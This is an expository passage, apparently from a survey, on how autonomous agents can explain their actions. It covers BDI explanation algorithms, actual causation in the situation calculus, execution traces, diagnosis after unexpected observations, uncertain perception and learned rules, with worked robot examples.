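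Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length. The definitions suggest why. A full answer accumulates preconditions from everything the agent did earlier and reasons from every choice higher in the tree, whereas a contrastive answer always omits the earlier preconditions and omits the higher choices whenever the foil branches off below them. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees that Winikoff did not generate, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics program.

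These results apply only to questions that name a foil. When no foil is named, the combined answer can be as long as the full one, as in the card question, but the test did not measure such answers. The conditions in the random trees were arbitrary labels, so the test could show how many factors remained, but not whether they were the right ones. When Winikoff showed some of these explanations to people, they preferred the contrastive version in some scenarios and the full one in others.

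### From debugging to explanation

Another group of methods starts from the record of a run instead of a tree, and grew out of debugging tools. The best-known forerunner is the Whyline, in which a programmer selects something a program did, or failed to do, and asks why. Winikoff (2017) reports in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* that the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for users of the programming language Alice. Koen Hindriks proposed similar questions for agent programs in 2012, and Winikoff then defined them and their answers precisely for AgentSpeak.

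He defines an explanation as an earlier point in the run where a different choice would have prevented the action. There may be many such points, so the debugger returns the nearest and lets the programmer ask "why?" again. If the programmer asks why the agent did not do something, the debugger finds a plan that contains the missing step and returns one of three answers: the plan's condition was false, the plan failed before it reached the step, or an earlier plan succeeded and made this one unnecessary.

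In Winikoff's example, an agent that has to deliver coloured blocks in a set order is already holding one blue block when it tries and fails to pick up a second. The programmer asks why it tried. The explanation is that the agent had the goal of delivering blocks, the next colour was blue, the second block was blue, and the agent was not holding the second block. This explanation is correct, and it lets the programmer see that the last condition is a mistake in the program. The plan should have required the agent not to be holding any block.

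In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted these debugging methods for people who use robots but don't program them. Their system translates the program's internal terms into English with a dictionary written for each application. Its explanations usually stop at the reason the agent selected a plan or formed an intention, but users can click for more. They also don't mention that earlier steps of the plan succeeded, which a programmer may need to know but a user would probably assume. The system could not yet answer why-not questions.

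Ex-Plan, the method that Davies and Esfandiari developed, takes an event from the record and a foil that the person supplies. It has four steps:

1. Find the plan π_R that produced the event.
2. Find the plans whose bodies contain the foil. If there are several, choose the plan π_F whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of π_R. One measure is the number of conditions the two plans share divided by the number that appear in either.
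3. List the conditions that π_F requires and π_R does not: Δ = Pre(π_F) \ Pre(π_R), where Pre(π) contains a plan's trigger and its context conditions.
4. For each condition in Δ, search backwards through the record for the last event that made it false before the agent selected π_R.

Suppose the household robot orders beer and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The foil plan is the first of the two shown earlier. Unlike the ordering plan, it requires that there be beer in the fridge and that the robot not already be holding one. The robot was holding nothing, so only the missing beer can have blocked the plan. In the record, the robot reached the fridge, dropped its belief that there was beer inside, and then selected the ordering plan. Ex-Plan returns these events in order.

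Winikoff's contrastive algorithm would also reduce this answer to the belief that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan adds when the robot came to believe this, which helps an owner who knows there was beer that morning. But Ex-Plan's answer can stop too early. In another of the three programs that Davies and Esfandiari tested, a self-driving car turns left instead of right because its belief that the route goes right was removed. A passenger would want to know about the traffic report that led to this change. Ex-Plan can trace the change back to the report only if the record links the change of belief to the plan that caused it.

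Davies and Esfandiari tested each of their three programs with only one question, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail on a large program. They also name a case the method cannot handle, in which both plans were applicable. Nothing then blocked the foil, and the agent's choice depended on how its platform picks between applicable plans. Ex-Plan cannot explain that choice unless the platform records a reason for it.

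### A preference with no reason behind it

Winikoff's algorithm returns a valuing in this case: the agent got its own card because it prefers its own card to a colleague's. The basic version of the algorithm infers this preference from the fact that both options were available and the agent took one of them. It then gives the preference as the reason for the choice, which makes the explanation circular. If a fault in the program had sent the agent to the kitchen, the explanation would still include a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

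Real platforms make this worse, because the preference is often nothing more than the order of the plans in the program. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues complain that this hides the designer's reasons. One of their examples has two plans for paying:

```
+!pay <= !cash.
+!pay <= !credit.
```

Neither the cash plan nor the credit plan has a condition, so the agent always tries cash first. The programmer may have wanted to avoid card fees, or may simply have thought of cash first. If the tree represents this as a free choice, the answer to "why cash instead of credit?" is that the agent prefers cash. An ordered choice is closer to how the program works, but it makes a later option available only if the conditions of all the earlier ones fail. Credit therefore never counts as something the agent could have chosen, and the answer contains no preference. At most, the agent can reply that it had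 cash.

This weakness affects the part of the explanation that people seem to value most. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that survey participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

An agent can explain its preferences if they are recorded with the reasons for them. In their full version, Winikoff and colleagues label each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and rank these attributes by importance. The agent can then explain that it went to the shop because the coffee there is best and quality matters most. If it chose the kitchen, it can explain that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. People can check these explanations against the labels, which they couldn't do if only the preference were recorded.

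The labels don't explain why quality matters most. One approach is to let the user decide. *Preference-based reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* describes agents whose users can specify, for example, a preferred airline, which the agent books if possible. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, go further by having the agent choose plans according to its user's moral values, so that it can explain a decision by those values. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues let a designer write conditional preferences, such as preferring not to travel but, when travelling, preferring not to reserve anything. Their method uses these preferences to work out the priorities between plans before the agent runs, so the order of the plans can be traced to what the designer wrote.

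Every chain of reasons ends somewhere. In Winikoff's debugger, asking "why?" often enough leads to the reply that this was the initial goal the programmer specified. A person asked why they like good coffee can also run out of reasons, and "I just do" is an acceptable answer because the liking is their own. But an agent's ranking was chosen by somebody else, who may have had a reason that isn't in the program. "My programmer listed the kitchen first" is therefore a better answer than "I prefer the kitchen", because it tells the listener whom to ask, even though it doesn't justify the order. If the designer has stored a reason with the ranking, as Merhout and Inclezan store an English sentence with each policy, the agent can repeat that reason, but nothing in the program can confirm that it is true.

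## Finding which earlier event caused an outcome

The methods so far explain an agent's beliefs and decisions. People also ask about outcomes, such as why a block is broken, and they usually want to know which event caused the outcome. A derivation from rules doesn't always identify that event. Suppose a robot drops a fragile block at step 0, which breaks it, then picks it up and drops it again at step 4. One of the robot's rules is that dropping a fragile block leaves it broken, so "the block is broken at step 5" follows from the second drop. It also follows from the first drop and inertia. Both derivations are correct, so a rule tracer could return either one, including the one based on the wrong drop.

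Research on actual causation tries to define which events in a history caused a particular outcome. This requires a language that can refer to histories, and one line of work uses the situation calculus.

### Naming a state by its history

The situation calculus is a logic in which each state is named by the actions that led to it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed it in 1969, and Raymond Reiter later developed it. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. If the robot drops block B1 in S₀ and then picks it up, the result is do(pickUp(B1), do(drop(B1), S₀)). The situations form a tree that branches wherever the agent could take more than one action. The name of a situation contains its whole history, whereas "step 2" in an answer set planner refers to a different state in each answer set.

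For each action, a precondition axiom gives the circumstances in which it is possible. For each fluent, a successor-state axiom gives the exact circumstances in which it is true after an action. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, use this one for broken blocks:

broken(b, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = drop(b) ∧ fragile(b, s)) ∨ broken(b, s)

A block is broken after an action if and only if the block was fragile and the action was dropping it, or it was already broken. The second condition replaces the inertia rule. If a fluent can also become false, its axiom includes the actions that make it false. For example, the robot is holding a block if it has just picked the block up, or was already holding it and has not just dropped it.

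Using "if and only if" requires the strong assumption that the axiom covers everything that can break a block. Any way of breaking a block that the axiom omits is impossible in the logic.

### When removing the cause changes nothing

Under a test that dates back to David Hume, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This "but-for" test fails when an outcome has redundant causes. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes soon afterwards, and either event is enough to start a fire. If one had not happened, the other would still have started the fire, so neither passes the test and the fire seems to have no cause.

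Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known way to identify a cause when the outcome would have happened without it. Their test checks whether removing the suspected cause changes the outcome while some other facts are held fixed. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have done so if the assassin hadn't. If we hold fixed that the backup did nothing, the victim survives without the assassin's act, so that act is a cause. Deciding which facts may be held fixed is hard, and Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through several versions. In a recent version, if a match and lightning both strike a forest and either would have been enough to start the fire, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

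That verdict ignores the order of events. If the match landed first and the forest was already burning when the lightning struck, most people would say that the match caused the fire. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) therefore bases its definition on the order of events.

### Achievement causes

Their definition starts with a description of the domain, a history σ of actions that took place, and an outcome φ that is true at the end of σ. An action α, which the agent or nature performed in an earlier situation σ′, is an achievement cause of φ if

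¬φ(σ′) ∧ ∀s (do(α, σ′) ⊑ s ⊑ σ → φ(s)),

where s ⊑ σ means that s is σ or comes before it in the same history. In words, φ was false just before α, became true with α, and stayed true until the end. The definition needs no imagined alternatives. If the forest was burning before the lightning struck, the lightning didn't make the fire true, so it is not a cause.

An action that meets this condition is only the last link. Batusov and Soutchanski find the earlier ones by searching backwards:

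1. Find the action that made the outcome true for good.
2. Work out what had to be true just before it, both for the action to be possible and for it to have this effect.
3. Treat that condition as a new outcome, and cut the history off just before the action.
4. Repeat until no remaining action made the condition true.

The second step uses regression, which replaces each fluent in the outcome with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom, inserts the action, and simplifies the result. Regressing "B1 is broken" through dropping B1 gives "B1 is fragile or already broken". The precondition axiom also requires the robot to be holding B1.

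Khan and Lespérance work through a history of five actions. The robot starts out holding B1, which is not fragile. It drops B1, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile), quenches another block B2, picks B1 up and drops it again. This time B1 breaks. The search runs as follows:

| Condition to account for | Action that made it true | Step |
|---|---|---|
| B1 is broken | Drop B1 | 4 |
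| B1 is fragile or broken, and the robot is holding it | Pick up B1 | 3 |
| B1 is fragile or broken, and the robot's hand is empty | Quench B1 | 1 |
| The robot's hand is empty | Drop B1 | 0 |

Quenching B2 isn't in the chain because it made none of these conditions true. The steps at which B1 merely stayed fragile aren't in the chain either, though a rule trace may include an inertia step for each of them.

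The chain still contains unnecessary actions. It includes the first drop because emptying the robot's hand made the pick-up possible. But the robot was holding B1 at the start, so it could have skipped both actions, quenched the block in its hand and then dropped it. The search removes actions that contributed nothing, but it keeps an unnecessary action if a later one depended on it.

### The outcome has to be the right one

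The result also depends on how the questioner describes the outcome. In a much-discussed example, an engineer flips a railway switch, which sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives. Batusov and Soutchanski's method searches backwards from the arrival. It reaches the condition that the train was on the left or the right track, and then the condition that the switch was set one way or the other. This last condition is always true, so the search ends without identifying the flip as a cause of the arrival. If the outcome were "the train is on the left-hand track", the flip would be a cause.

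Researchers disagree about such cases. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts the flip as a cause of the arrival, but the later version doesn't. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens argue that the train and assassin stories have the same structure, and conclude that the assassin didn't cause the death, since the victim would have died anyway. Batusov and Soutchanski reply that the assassin story has two competing actions, while the train story has one action and its absence. They count the assassin as a cause because the assassin poisoned the cup and the backup did nothing. Their answer seems better for an agent's explanations, since someone who asks how the victim died wants to hear who poisoned the coffee.

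The two approaches are closer than these disputes suggest. Batusov and Soutchanski translate Halpern and Pearl's models into the situation calculus and compare their own chains with the later definition. Under that definition, an event is a cause by itself exactly when it appears in the chain for every possible order of the events, and part of a joint cause exactly when it appears for at least one order. The match and the lightning are a joint cause because each starts the fire in some of the possible orders.

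### What the agent knows about causes

So far the causes have been facts about the history, whether or not the robot could identify them. Khan and Lespérance add the robot's knowledge, which they represent as a set of situations that the robot cannot tell apart from the real one. The robot knows that an action was a cause if the action was a cause in all of these situations.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether B1 was fragile at the start. If it was, the first drop broke it and nothing afterwards mattered.

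| Step | Action | B1 not fragile at the start | B1 fragile at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drop B1 | Cause | Cause |
| 1 | Quench B1 | Cause | Not a cause |
| 2 | Quench B2 | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| 3 | Pick up B1 | Cause | Not a cause |
| 4 | Drop B1 | Cause | Not a cause |

The robot knows that the first drop was a cause and that quenching B2 was not, but it is unsure about the other three actions. It also can't tell whether the first drop broke the block or only freed its hand. If it knows that the blocks that were fragile at the start are exactly the glass ones, it can find out by testing whether B1 is glass. The test shows that B1 isn't, and the robot then knows the whole chain of causes. An agent could use this result to decide what to inspect before it answers a question about a failure.

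Gaining knowledge can be a cause. In another of Khan and Lespérance's examples, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Withdrawing money requires having the card and knowing the PIN, so the causes of the thief having $500 are going to the bank, peeking at the PIN, stealing the card and withdrawing the money, but not waiting in the queue, leaving it or drinking the coffee.

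Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, consider whether a system's design guarantees that the people it affects will have such knowledge. In their example, a job applicant gets an offer only if two attributes match the recruiter's preferences. The requirement is that every rejected applicant knows of some application that would have succeeded. A version of the system that reveals the preferences after the decision meets this requirement. A version that keeps them hidden does not, because a rejected applicant knows only that something should have been different. For any system with finitely many states, an algorithm can check such a requirement before anyone uses it.

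### Causes of intentions

When the outcome is the result of someone's deliberate action, a chain of physical causes leaves out the reason for acting. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, extend the search to intentions. Each of their agents has goals in order of priority, and it intends the highest-priority goals that are compatible with one another and with what it knows. Its intentions can therefore change when it learns something or when another agent makes a request. Under their definition, an action explains an outcome in either of two cases:

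- it caused the outcome;
- it caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome.

Their example has a rescue drone that must reach a destination. It would also like to pass through its usual stop on the way, but there is a thunderstorm there, which only the controller knows about. The history has seven actions:

1. The drone takes off.
2. The controller tells it about the storm.
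3. The controller asks it to visit an alternative stop.
4. The controller tells a second drone about the storm.
5. The controller sends the second drone a request too.
6. The first drone flies to the alternative stop.
7. It flies on to the destination.

Someone asks why the drone visited the alternative stop. The direct cause is its flight there at step 6. The drone made that flight because it intended to visit the stop, and the only cause of this intention was the controller's request at step 3. The explanation is therefore that the drone flew there because the controller had asked it to. Under the definition, the take-off is also a cause, since a drone has to be in the air to fly anywhere, but the messages to the second drone are not.

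The causal chain also leaves out the storm, although most people would want to hear about it. The warning at step 2 made the drone give up its usual stop, but it didn't create the intention to visit the other one. In this model drones adopt every request, so the controller's request would have been enough without the warning. The controller presumably made the request because of the storm, but it knew about the storm from the start, and no action in the history gave it that knowledge. A method that returns only actions can't return a fact that was true all along. To mention the storm, an agent would have to combine the causal chain with the beliefs and preferences that a BDI explanation reports.

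Rostamigiv and Khan also assume a separate module that recognises the intention behind each action, but don't specify how it works. An agent that records its own intentions could supply them directly, but an outside observer has to infer them, and a wrong inference would lead to a wrong explanation.

### What the search depends on

A causal search requires a complete model of the agent's actions and a record of what happened. If the blocks robot had no rule that quenching makes a block fragile, its model would predict that B1 was intact at the end, and the search would find no cause. If a person knocked B1 off the table and the record didn't include it, the search could only find causes among the robot's own actions. Someone would first have to infer the missing event. With a complete model and record, the search takes fairly little computation. Khan and Lespérance prove that when the history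 is known, a program can use regression to answer questions about causes without exploring other courses of events.

Achievement causes also exclude actions that prevented something. If a robot recharges before its battery runs out, recharging doesn't make "the battery is not empty" true, because it was already true. Batusov and Soutchanski call an action that protects an existing condition from a later threat a maintenance cause, and have studied how to combine the two kinds of cause. Rostamigiv and Khan use only achievement causes in their explanations, and they assume that every action has one possible result and that actions happen one at a time in a known order.

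Recent work relaxes several of these assumptions. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2024), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, let the environment determine how an action turns out, and distinguish actions that certainly cause an outcome from those that possibly do. The number of ways events could unfold grows exponentially with the number of actions, so they extend regression to avoid listing them all. A 2025 follow-up, *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, covers what agents know about causes in these domains. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, define causes for settings where several agents act at once.

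Another extension deals with gradual change. If a robot switches on a kettle and then sets the table, the water may boil while the robot is putting down a fork, but the cause is switching on the kettle. In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) first find the conditions that governed the change when the outcome occurred (here, that the kettle was on) and then find the action that brought those conditions about.

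They also repair the but-for test. Their version removes the cause together with every action that would have produced the outcome in its place. For the forest fire, it removes both the match and the lightning. They prove that the outcome then no longer occurs, provided the remaining actions are still possible and no condition that could produce the outcome held at the start. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) instead builds the comparison with other histories into its definition of a cause. Its causal chains include everything in Batusov and Soutchanski's and sometimes more, so explanations based on its chains may be longer.

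The software is less developed than the definitions. In July 2026 Khan wrote that he and Soutchanski had implemented a causal reasoning engine and that he hoped to release a better and more general version. The blocks, bank and drone histories have at most seven actions each, and none comes from a real agent's log, so they don't show how long or how readable a causal chain would be after an agent had worked for hours.

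## Explaining decisions after errors, failed actions and changed beliefs

In a trial by Gomez and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to take a bottle and a cup from an office to a library. While it was carrying the bottle there, someone moved the cup to the library. One version of the robot monitored only the results of its own actions. It put the bottle down, went back to the office and found no cup there.

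Suppose someone then asks why the robot went back to the office. When it set off, it believed that the cup was still there, but by now it believes that the cup is in the library. If it explained the trip using its present beliefs, it would wrongly say that it went to the office to fetch a cup it believed to be in the library. It can give the correct reason only if it recorded its earlier belief before dropping it.

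In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues describe what such a record needs. Their execution trace is a sequence of pairs, each containing the agent's state and a "changer", which is anything that changes that state, such as an action, a new goal or an updated belief. The changers alone are enough for a program that only checks whether the agent broke a rule, but an explainer also needs the states, because the agent selects a plan by checking conditions against its beliefs at that moment. Their logger works with Jason, a platform for running AgentSpeak programs. In each reasoning cycle, it records the agent's beliefs and plans, then what the agent perceived and which event it selected. For a toy cleaning robot, one cycle fills 20 lines even with most of the plans cut short.

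Another option is to store when each belief began and ended. In an example from *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a student believes they have passed all their exams until a notice of failure arrives and a new belief replaces the old one. Storing these times takes less space than copying every belief in every cycle, and a program can still reconstruct what the agent believed at any moment.

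### Reasons with a time attached

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute explanations from a trace of this kind. It collects much the same desires, beliefs and valuings as the algorithm for goal-plan trees, but takes them from the trace and attaches a time to each. For the question "why did you do x at time t?", it collects a goal if the goal's plan contains x, either directly or inside the plan for a subgoal. It assigns the time when the agent selected the plan to the goal, the plan's condition and the reasons for choosing that plan over others, and it assigns time t to the preconditions of x.

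When AgentSpeaX explains a Jason agent, it reports a preference only if the program contains one. The order in which the programmer wrote the plans does not count as a preference.

The test case is a cleaning robot that checks a grid for rubbish, one square at a time. If the square is clean, its plan is to move to the next square and adopt the goal of checking squares again. If there is rubbish, a different plan leads it to pick the rubbish up and take it away. Here is the answer to why it picked up rubbish at time 2, put into plain words:

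| Time | Factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | It had the goal of checking squares; there was no rubbish where it stood |
| 2 | It had the goals of checking squares, taking the rubbish, making sure it had picked it up, and carrying it away; there was rubbish where it stood; the plan for a clean square did not apply |

The second check took place inside the first because the plan for a clean square ends by calling for another check, which makes the plan recursive. Without the times, the explanation would include both that there was rubbish and that there was none. Winikoff's 2021 algorithm has this problem because it works from the plan as written, where one piece of text stands for every repetition.

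Recursion also makes the answers long. Under the same rules, a robot that crossed 50 clean squares before finding rubbish would list all 50 reports of no rubbish. The reports are true, and the robot would not have reached the rubbish without them, but few people would want to read them all.

Agents can also ask each other these questions. AgentSpeaX adds two message types to KQML, a language for communication between agents. An AskWhy message names an action, a time and, optionally, a foil. The sender suspends its current task until it receives a TellWhy message in reply. This contains the set of factors, or an empty set if the action did not happen at that time. The sender's programmer decides what it does with the factors. It might show them to a person, ask a further question or use them in its own planning.

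The method assumes that each step appears in only one plan instance, so the programmer must rename any step that appears in more than one. AgentSpeaX uses an action's preconditions and effects only if someone has stated them. It can trace a derived belief through simple rules, such as "a room with visible debris is dirty", but not through rules that are recursive or contain default negation. Winikoff and colleagues argue that these limits can make an explanation less detailed or add unnecessary factors, but never make it wrong.

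AgentSpeaX does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief, which is a more serious gap for an agent in a changing world. If a robot has a plan for what to do when a block disappears, explaining its reaction requires a link from the new belief back to whatever produced it, and the trace has no such link. The evaluation also shows only that the method can work. The researchers built a prototype in the programming language Prolog, translated the cleaning robot's traces into it by hand, and showed the answer to one question.

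### When an observation contradicts a prediction

A trace can show that a belief changed. To explain why it changed, the agent has to work out what went wrong, and an agent that reasons with rules can do much of this with the solver it already uses for planning. Gomez and colleagues' program contains two constraints that they call reality checks:

```
← holds(F, I),  obs(F, false, I)
← ¬holds(F, I), obs(F, true, I)
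```

The first constraint excludes any answer set in which a fluent is true at a step when the robot observed it to be false, and the second excludes any in which a fluent is false when the robot observed it to be true. When an observation contradicts the robot's predictions, the program therefore has no answer set.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, Balduccini and Gelfond say a symptom occurs when the agent's recorded history is consistent by itself but inconsistent with new observations. An explanation is a set of outside events that the agent did not see and that would make the history consistent with the observations. To find one, they add a choice rule that allows any outside event at any past step, and let the solver search. They call this "planning in the past". Son and colleagues likewise describe planning and diagnosis as two uses of the same domain description and core algorithm.

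Gomez and colleagues' robot can also restore consistency by giving up a default. Suppose it assumes that books are usually in the library, then finds one in the kitchen. Either this book was an exception from the start, or someone moved it. The robot tries exceptions first and considers outside events only if exceptions can't account for what it observed, because its designers assumed that exceptions are more common. In a house where people often carry books around, the robot would often infer the wrong history and repeat the mistake in its explanations.

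One of their trials shows the whole process on blocks. A robot arm had to move blocks from a red zone on the left of a table, across a green zone, to a yellow zone on the right. It delivered the first block and started back for the second. Meanwhile someone moved the first block into the green zone, and the robot saw it there as its arm passed over. If we call the first pick-up step 0, the put-down happens at step 3 and the surprise comes at step 5:

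1. The put-down leaves the block in the yellow zone at step 4, and inertia keeps it there at step 5. An object can be in only one place, so the robot predicts that the block is not in the green zone.
2. The camera shows the block in the green zone at step 5. A reality check fails, and the program has no answer set.
3. Dropping a default does not help. The defaults concern where things were at the beginning, and the robot has moved this block since then.
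4. Assuming that someone moved the block at step 4 restores consistency. No earlier step would work, because the robot was holding the block until it put it down.
5. The robot checks whether the rest of its plan would still reach the goal. It would not, since the first block would stay in the green zone. The robot therefore classes the plan as futile, stops, and makes a new plan that delivers both blocks.

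Different questions about this episode need different parts of the record. To explain why it started back at step 4, the robot has to cite its earlier belief that the first block was in place. To explain why it stopped, it has to cite the observation and the failed check on its plan. If someone asks how the block got into the green zone, the robot should answer that somebody must have moved it, without suggesting that it saw this happen, because it did not.

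Diagnosis can also produce false explanations. In the example of the robot that went back to the office for the cup, the solver accounts for the missing cup by adding an event in which someone moved it before the robot turned back. The new answer set therefore places the cup in the library at the step when the robot set off for the office. An explainer that looked up that step in the new answer set would give the same false explanation as before. Step numbers don't prevent this, because they show which moment a statement is about, not when the robot believed it. The robot must keep the answer set it planned with as well as the corrected one.

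### Rival diagnoses

The blocks case has only one possible cause and one possible time, but Balduccini and Gelfond's main example has several possible explanations. An agent closes a switch to light a bulb, and the bulb stays dark. The bulb may have broken, a power surge may have damaged the relay that connects the switch to the bulb, or both may have happened. The solver returns all three as candidate diagnoses, each with a list of damaged parts. A candidate becomes a diagnosis if tests show that every part on its list is faulty.

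Even a diagnosis that passes these tests can be wrong. In one version of the story, the bulb has no protection against surges. The agent suspects that the bulb broke on its own, tests it, finds it faulty and has it repaired, but there is still no light. It then has to conclude that a surge damaged both the bulb and the relay. If someone asks why it had only the bulb repaired, it should give its first diagnosis as the reason, although it no longer accepts that diagnosis.

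A robot can diagnose an error only if it detects it. Gomez and colleagues compared their robot with one that monitored only its current action, in about 800 pairs of simulated trials for each of five scenarios. Their robot succeeded in every trial, and the simpler one succeeded in 74% overall. In the hardest scenario, someone took away a book that the robot had already delivered, and the simpler robot never reached its goal. If asked why it had stopped, it could only have answered that both books were in the library. This answer would have reported its belief accurately, but the belief was false, and only someone who looked in the library would have found that out.

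### From sensor readings to facts

Balduccini and Gelfond assume that the agent's observations are correct, which is a safe assumption for a switch but not for a camera. Colaco and Sridharan (2015), in *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics*, describe how a robot waiter turns uncertain readings into statements that its rules can use. For each possibility E, such as a dish being in a certain area, the robot stores a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation O:

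p(E | O) = p(O | E) p(E) / [p(O | E) p(E) + p(O | ¬E) p(¬E)]

Suppose the blocks robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the blue block is on the orange one. Its vision software reports this arrangement 90% of the time when the blue block is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. One positive report raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and a second raises it to about 0.95. Once the probability passes a threshold such as 0.85, the robot adds "the blue block is on the orange block" to its program as a certain fact.

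A robot saves time by treating likely facts as certain. In Colaco and Sridharan's simulations, a robot that used only probabilities was about as accurate as one that combined them with logic, but took 3.3 times as long. A robot that used only logic was about as fast as the combined system but only 82% as accurate. If the robot treats a false statement as certain, a later observation will often contradict it, and the robot can then withdraw it.

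The explanation "Because the blue block is on the orange block" reads the same whether the robot was 86% or 99.9% sure. Small doubts also add up. If a plan depends on five independent facts, each with a probability of 0.86, the chance that all five are true is 0.86⁵, or about 47%, but a trace of the plan presents them all as certain.

Perception errors can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the trial with the coloured zones, the camera might have misjudged the position of a block that nobody had touched. The robot would still conclude that someone had moved it, because the reality checks treat the observation as certain. The risk is considerable, since Mota and Sridharan report that their robot misrecognised spatial relations about 15% of the time.

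A robot could avoid most of these problems by planning with the certain statement and storing the probability beside it in the trace. It could then answer that it was 86% sure the orange block was covered. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) goes further and proposes storing the raw sensor data with the belief the agent drew from it. In the paper's example, a robot that changes its route because of an obstacle could show the operator a picture of it along with the explanation, so the operator can check whether anything was there.

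BDI agents need a similar record. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a belief revision function, which checks new perceptions for conflicts with existing beliefs before the agent accepts the perceptions. A false belief may come from a bad sensor reading or from a mistake in this function. Ancona and colleagues' logger records perceptions separately from beliefs, so an engineer can find out which of the two caused the false belief.

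### When the rules are wrong

When no outside event accounts for what the agent saw, Balduccini and Gelfond advise looking for an error in the model. Mota and Sridharan's robot does this itself, by learning the rules it lacks. It looks for a missing executability condition when an action did not have an expected effect, and for a missing causal law when an action had an unexpected one.

Sridharan gives an example in which a robot with a light arm tries to pick up a heavy cup and fails. It then learns this rule:

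```
impossible pickup(rob1, C) if arm(rob1, light), obj_weight(C, heavy)
```

The robot trains a decision tree on simulated attempts at the action and takes candidates for such rules from the tree's reliable branches. It tests these candidates on examples it has not yet used and keeps only those that appear in several rounds of learning. It also merges similar rules, choosing the combination that classifies ten labelled scenes most accurately. Each learned rule has a strength that decays if the robot neither uses nor relearns the rule, and the robot deletes rules that become too weak.

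Some wrong rules get through, usually because they contain an unnecessary condition. Mota and Sridharan give an example with two conditions for concluding that the robot is no longer holding an object. The first, that the robot has just put the object down, is correct. The second, that there was some object the robot was not holding, is unnecessary. Since the robot holds only one thing at a time, the second condition is true whenever another object is around, so it almost never changes what the robot does. But it does change the explanation. Asked why it believes that the blue block is no longer in its hand, the robot might answer that it put the block down and was not holding the toy pig. This accurately describes how the program reached its conclusion, but the pig has nothing to do with why the block is no longer in the robot's hand.

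A mistaken condition could do more harm than an unnecessary one. If all the heavy cups in the robot's examples were red, it might learn that it cannot lift red cups. It would then refuse to lift red cups that were light enough to lift, and give their colour as the reason. A person who heard this explanation would at least know which rule to correct.

Because the robot learns, it also has to remember its old rules to explain past actions. Once it has learned about heavy cups, its current rules imply that picking one up is impossible, so they cannot explain why it tried. The explanation has to use the rules it had then, which did not forbid the attempt. An old decision may also have depended on a rule that has since decayed and disappeared. Jason's logger covers such changes for BDI agents because it records the agent's plans along with its beliefs.

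### Asking what an agent will refuse to do

The questions so far have been about the past, but a safety inspector may be more interested in what a robot will refuse to do. Luckcuck and colleagues consider a wheeled rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste, taking radiation readings and keeping a set distance from the steel drums. The inspector picks a place too close to a drum, Waypoint X, and asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?"

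A trace cannot show why the rover doesn't go to Waypoint X, because the rover has never tried to go there. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a dry run. In their design, a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and an explainer receives all the information the agent does. The explainer instructs the agent to go to Waypoint X, the agent looks for a way to do it, and the explainer reports what stopped it. In this case, the rover's map shows the waypoint closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

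A robot that plans with ASP can do much the same by requiring the action at a future step and solving the problem again, as it does for questions about alternatives to past actions. Sridharan's robot also runs simulations to answer questions about consequences. When someone asked what would happen if it rolled a ball, it replied that the structure of blocks would be unstable.

The rover's answer applies only to what it believes now. If someone moved a drum and the map was out of date, the rover might avoid the drum's old position and drive up to its new one. Learning a new plan could also change the answer. For inspectors who want a guarantee that covers more than one situation, Luckcuck and colleagues point to model checking, in which a program examines every way the agent's code could run and tests whether a required property always holds. But it checks the agent's decisions against its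 beliefs, so it cannot ensure that the map is right.

Luckcuck and colleagues had not built their system, and they note that existing agents would need changes before they could do a dry run. The most important change is to keep the dry run separate from the real controls. They describe an explainer that triggers the agent to attempt the plan and waits for the attempt to fail. If the safety rule were missing, the attempt would succeed, and the rover would drive towards the drum in response to the inspector's question. They suggest also asking such questions in simulation, before the agent is connected to the robot.

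## Agents whose decisions are not made by rules

In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, the rover can explain why it won't go to Waypoint X because the rule about drums is part of the program that controls it. Most of the capable agents of 2026 have no such rules. Some are language models. Others follow policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts until it mostly takes the actions that bring the most reward. A trained policy might keep a rover away from drums as dependably as a rule would, but it contains no statement about drums that an algorithm could find.

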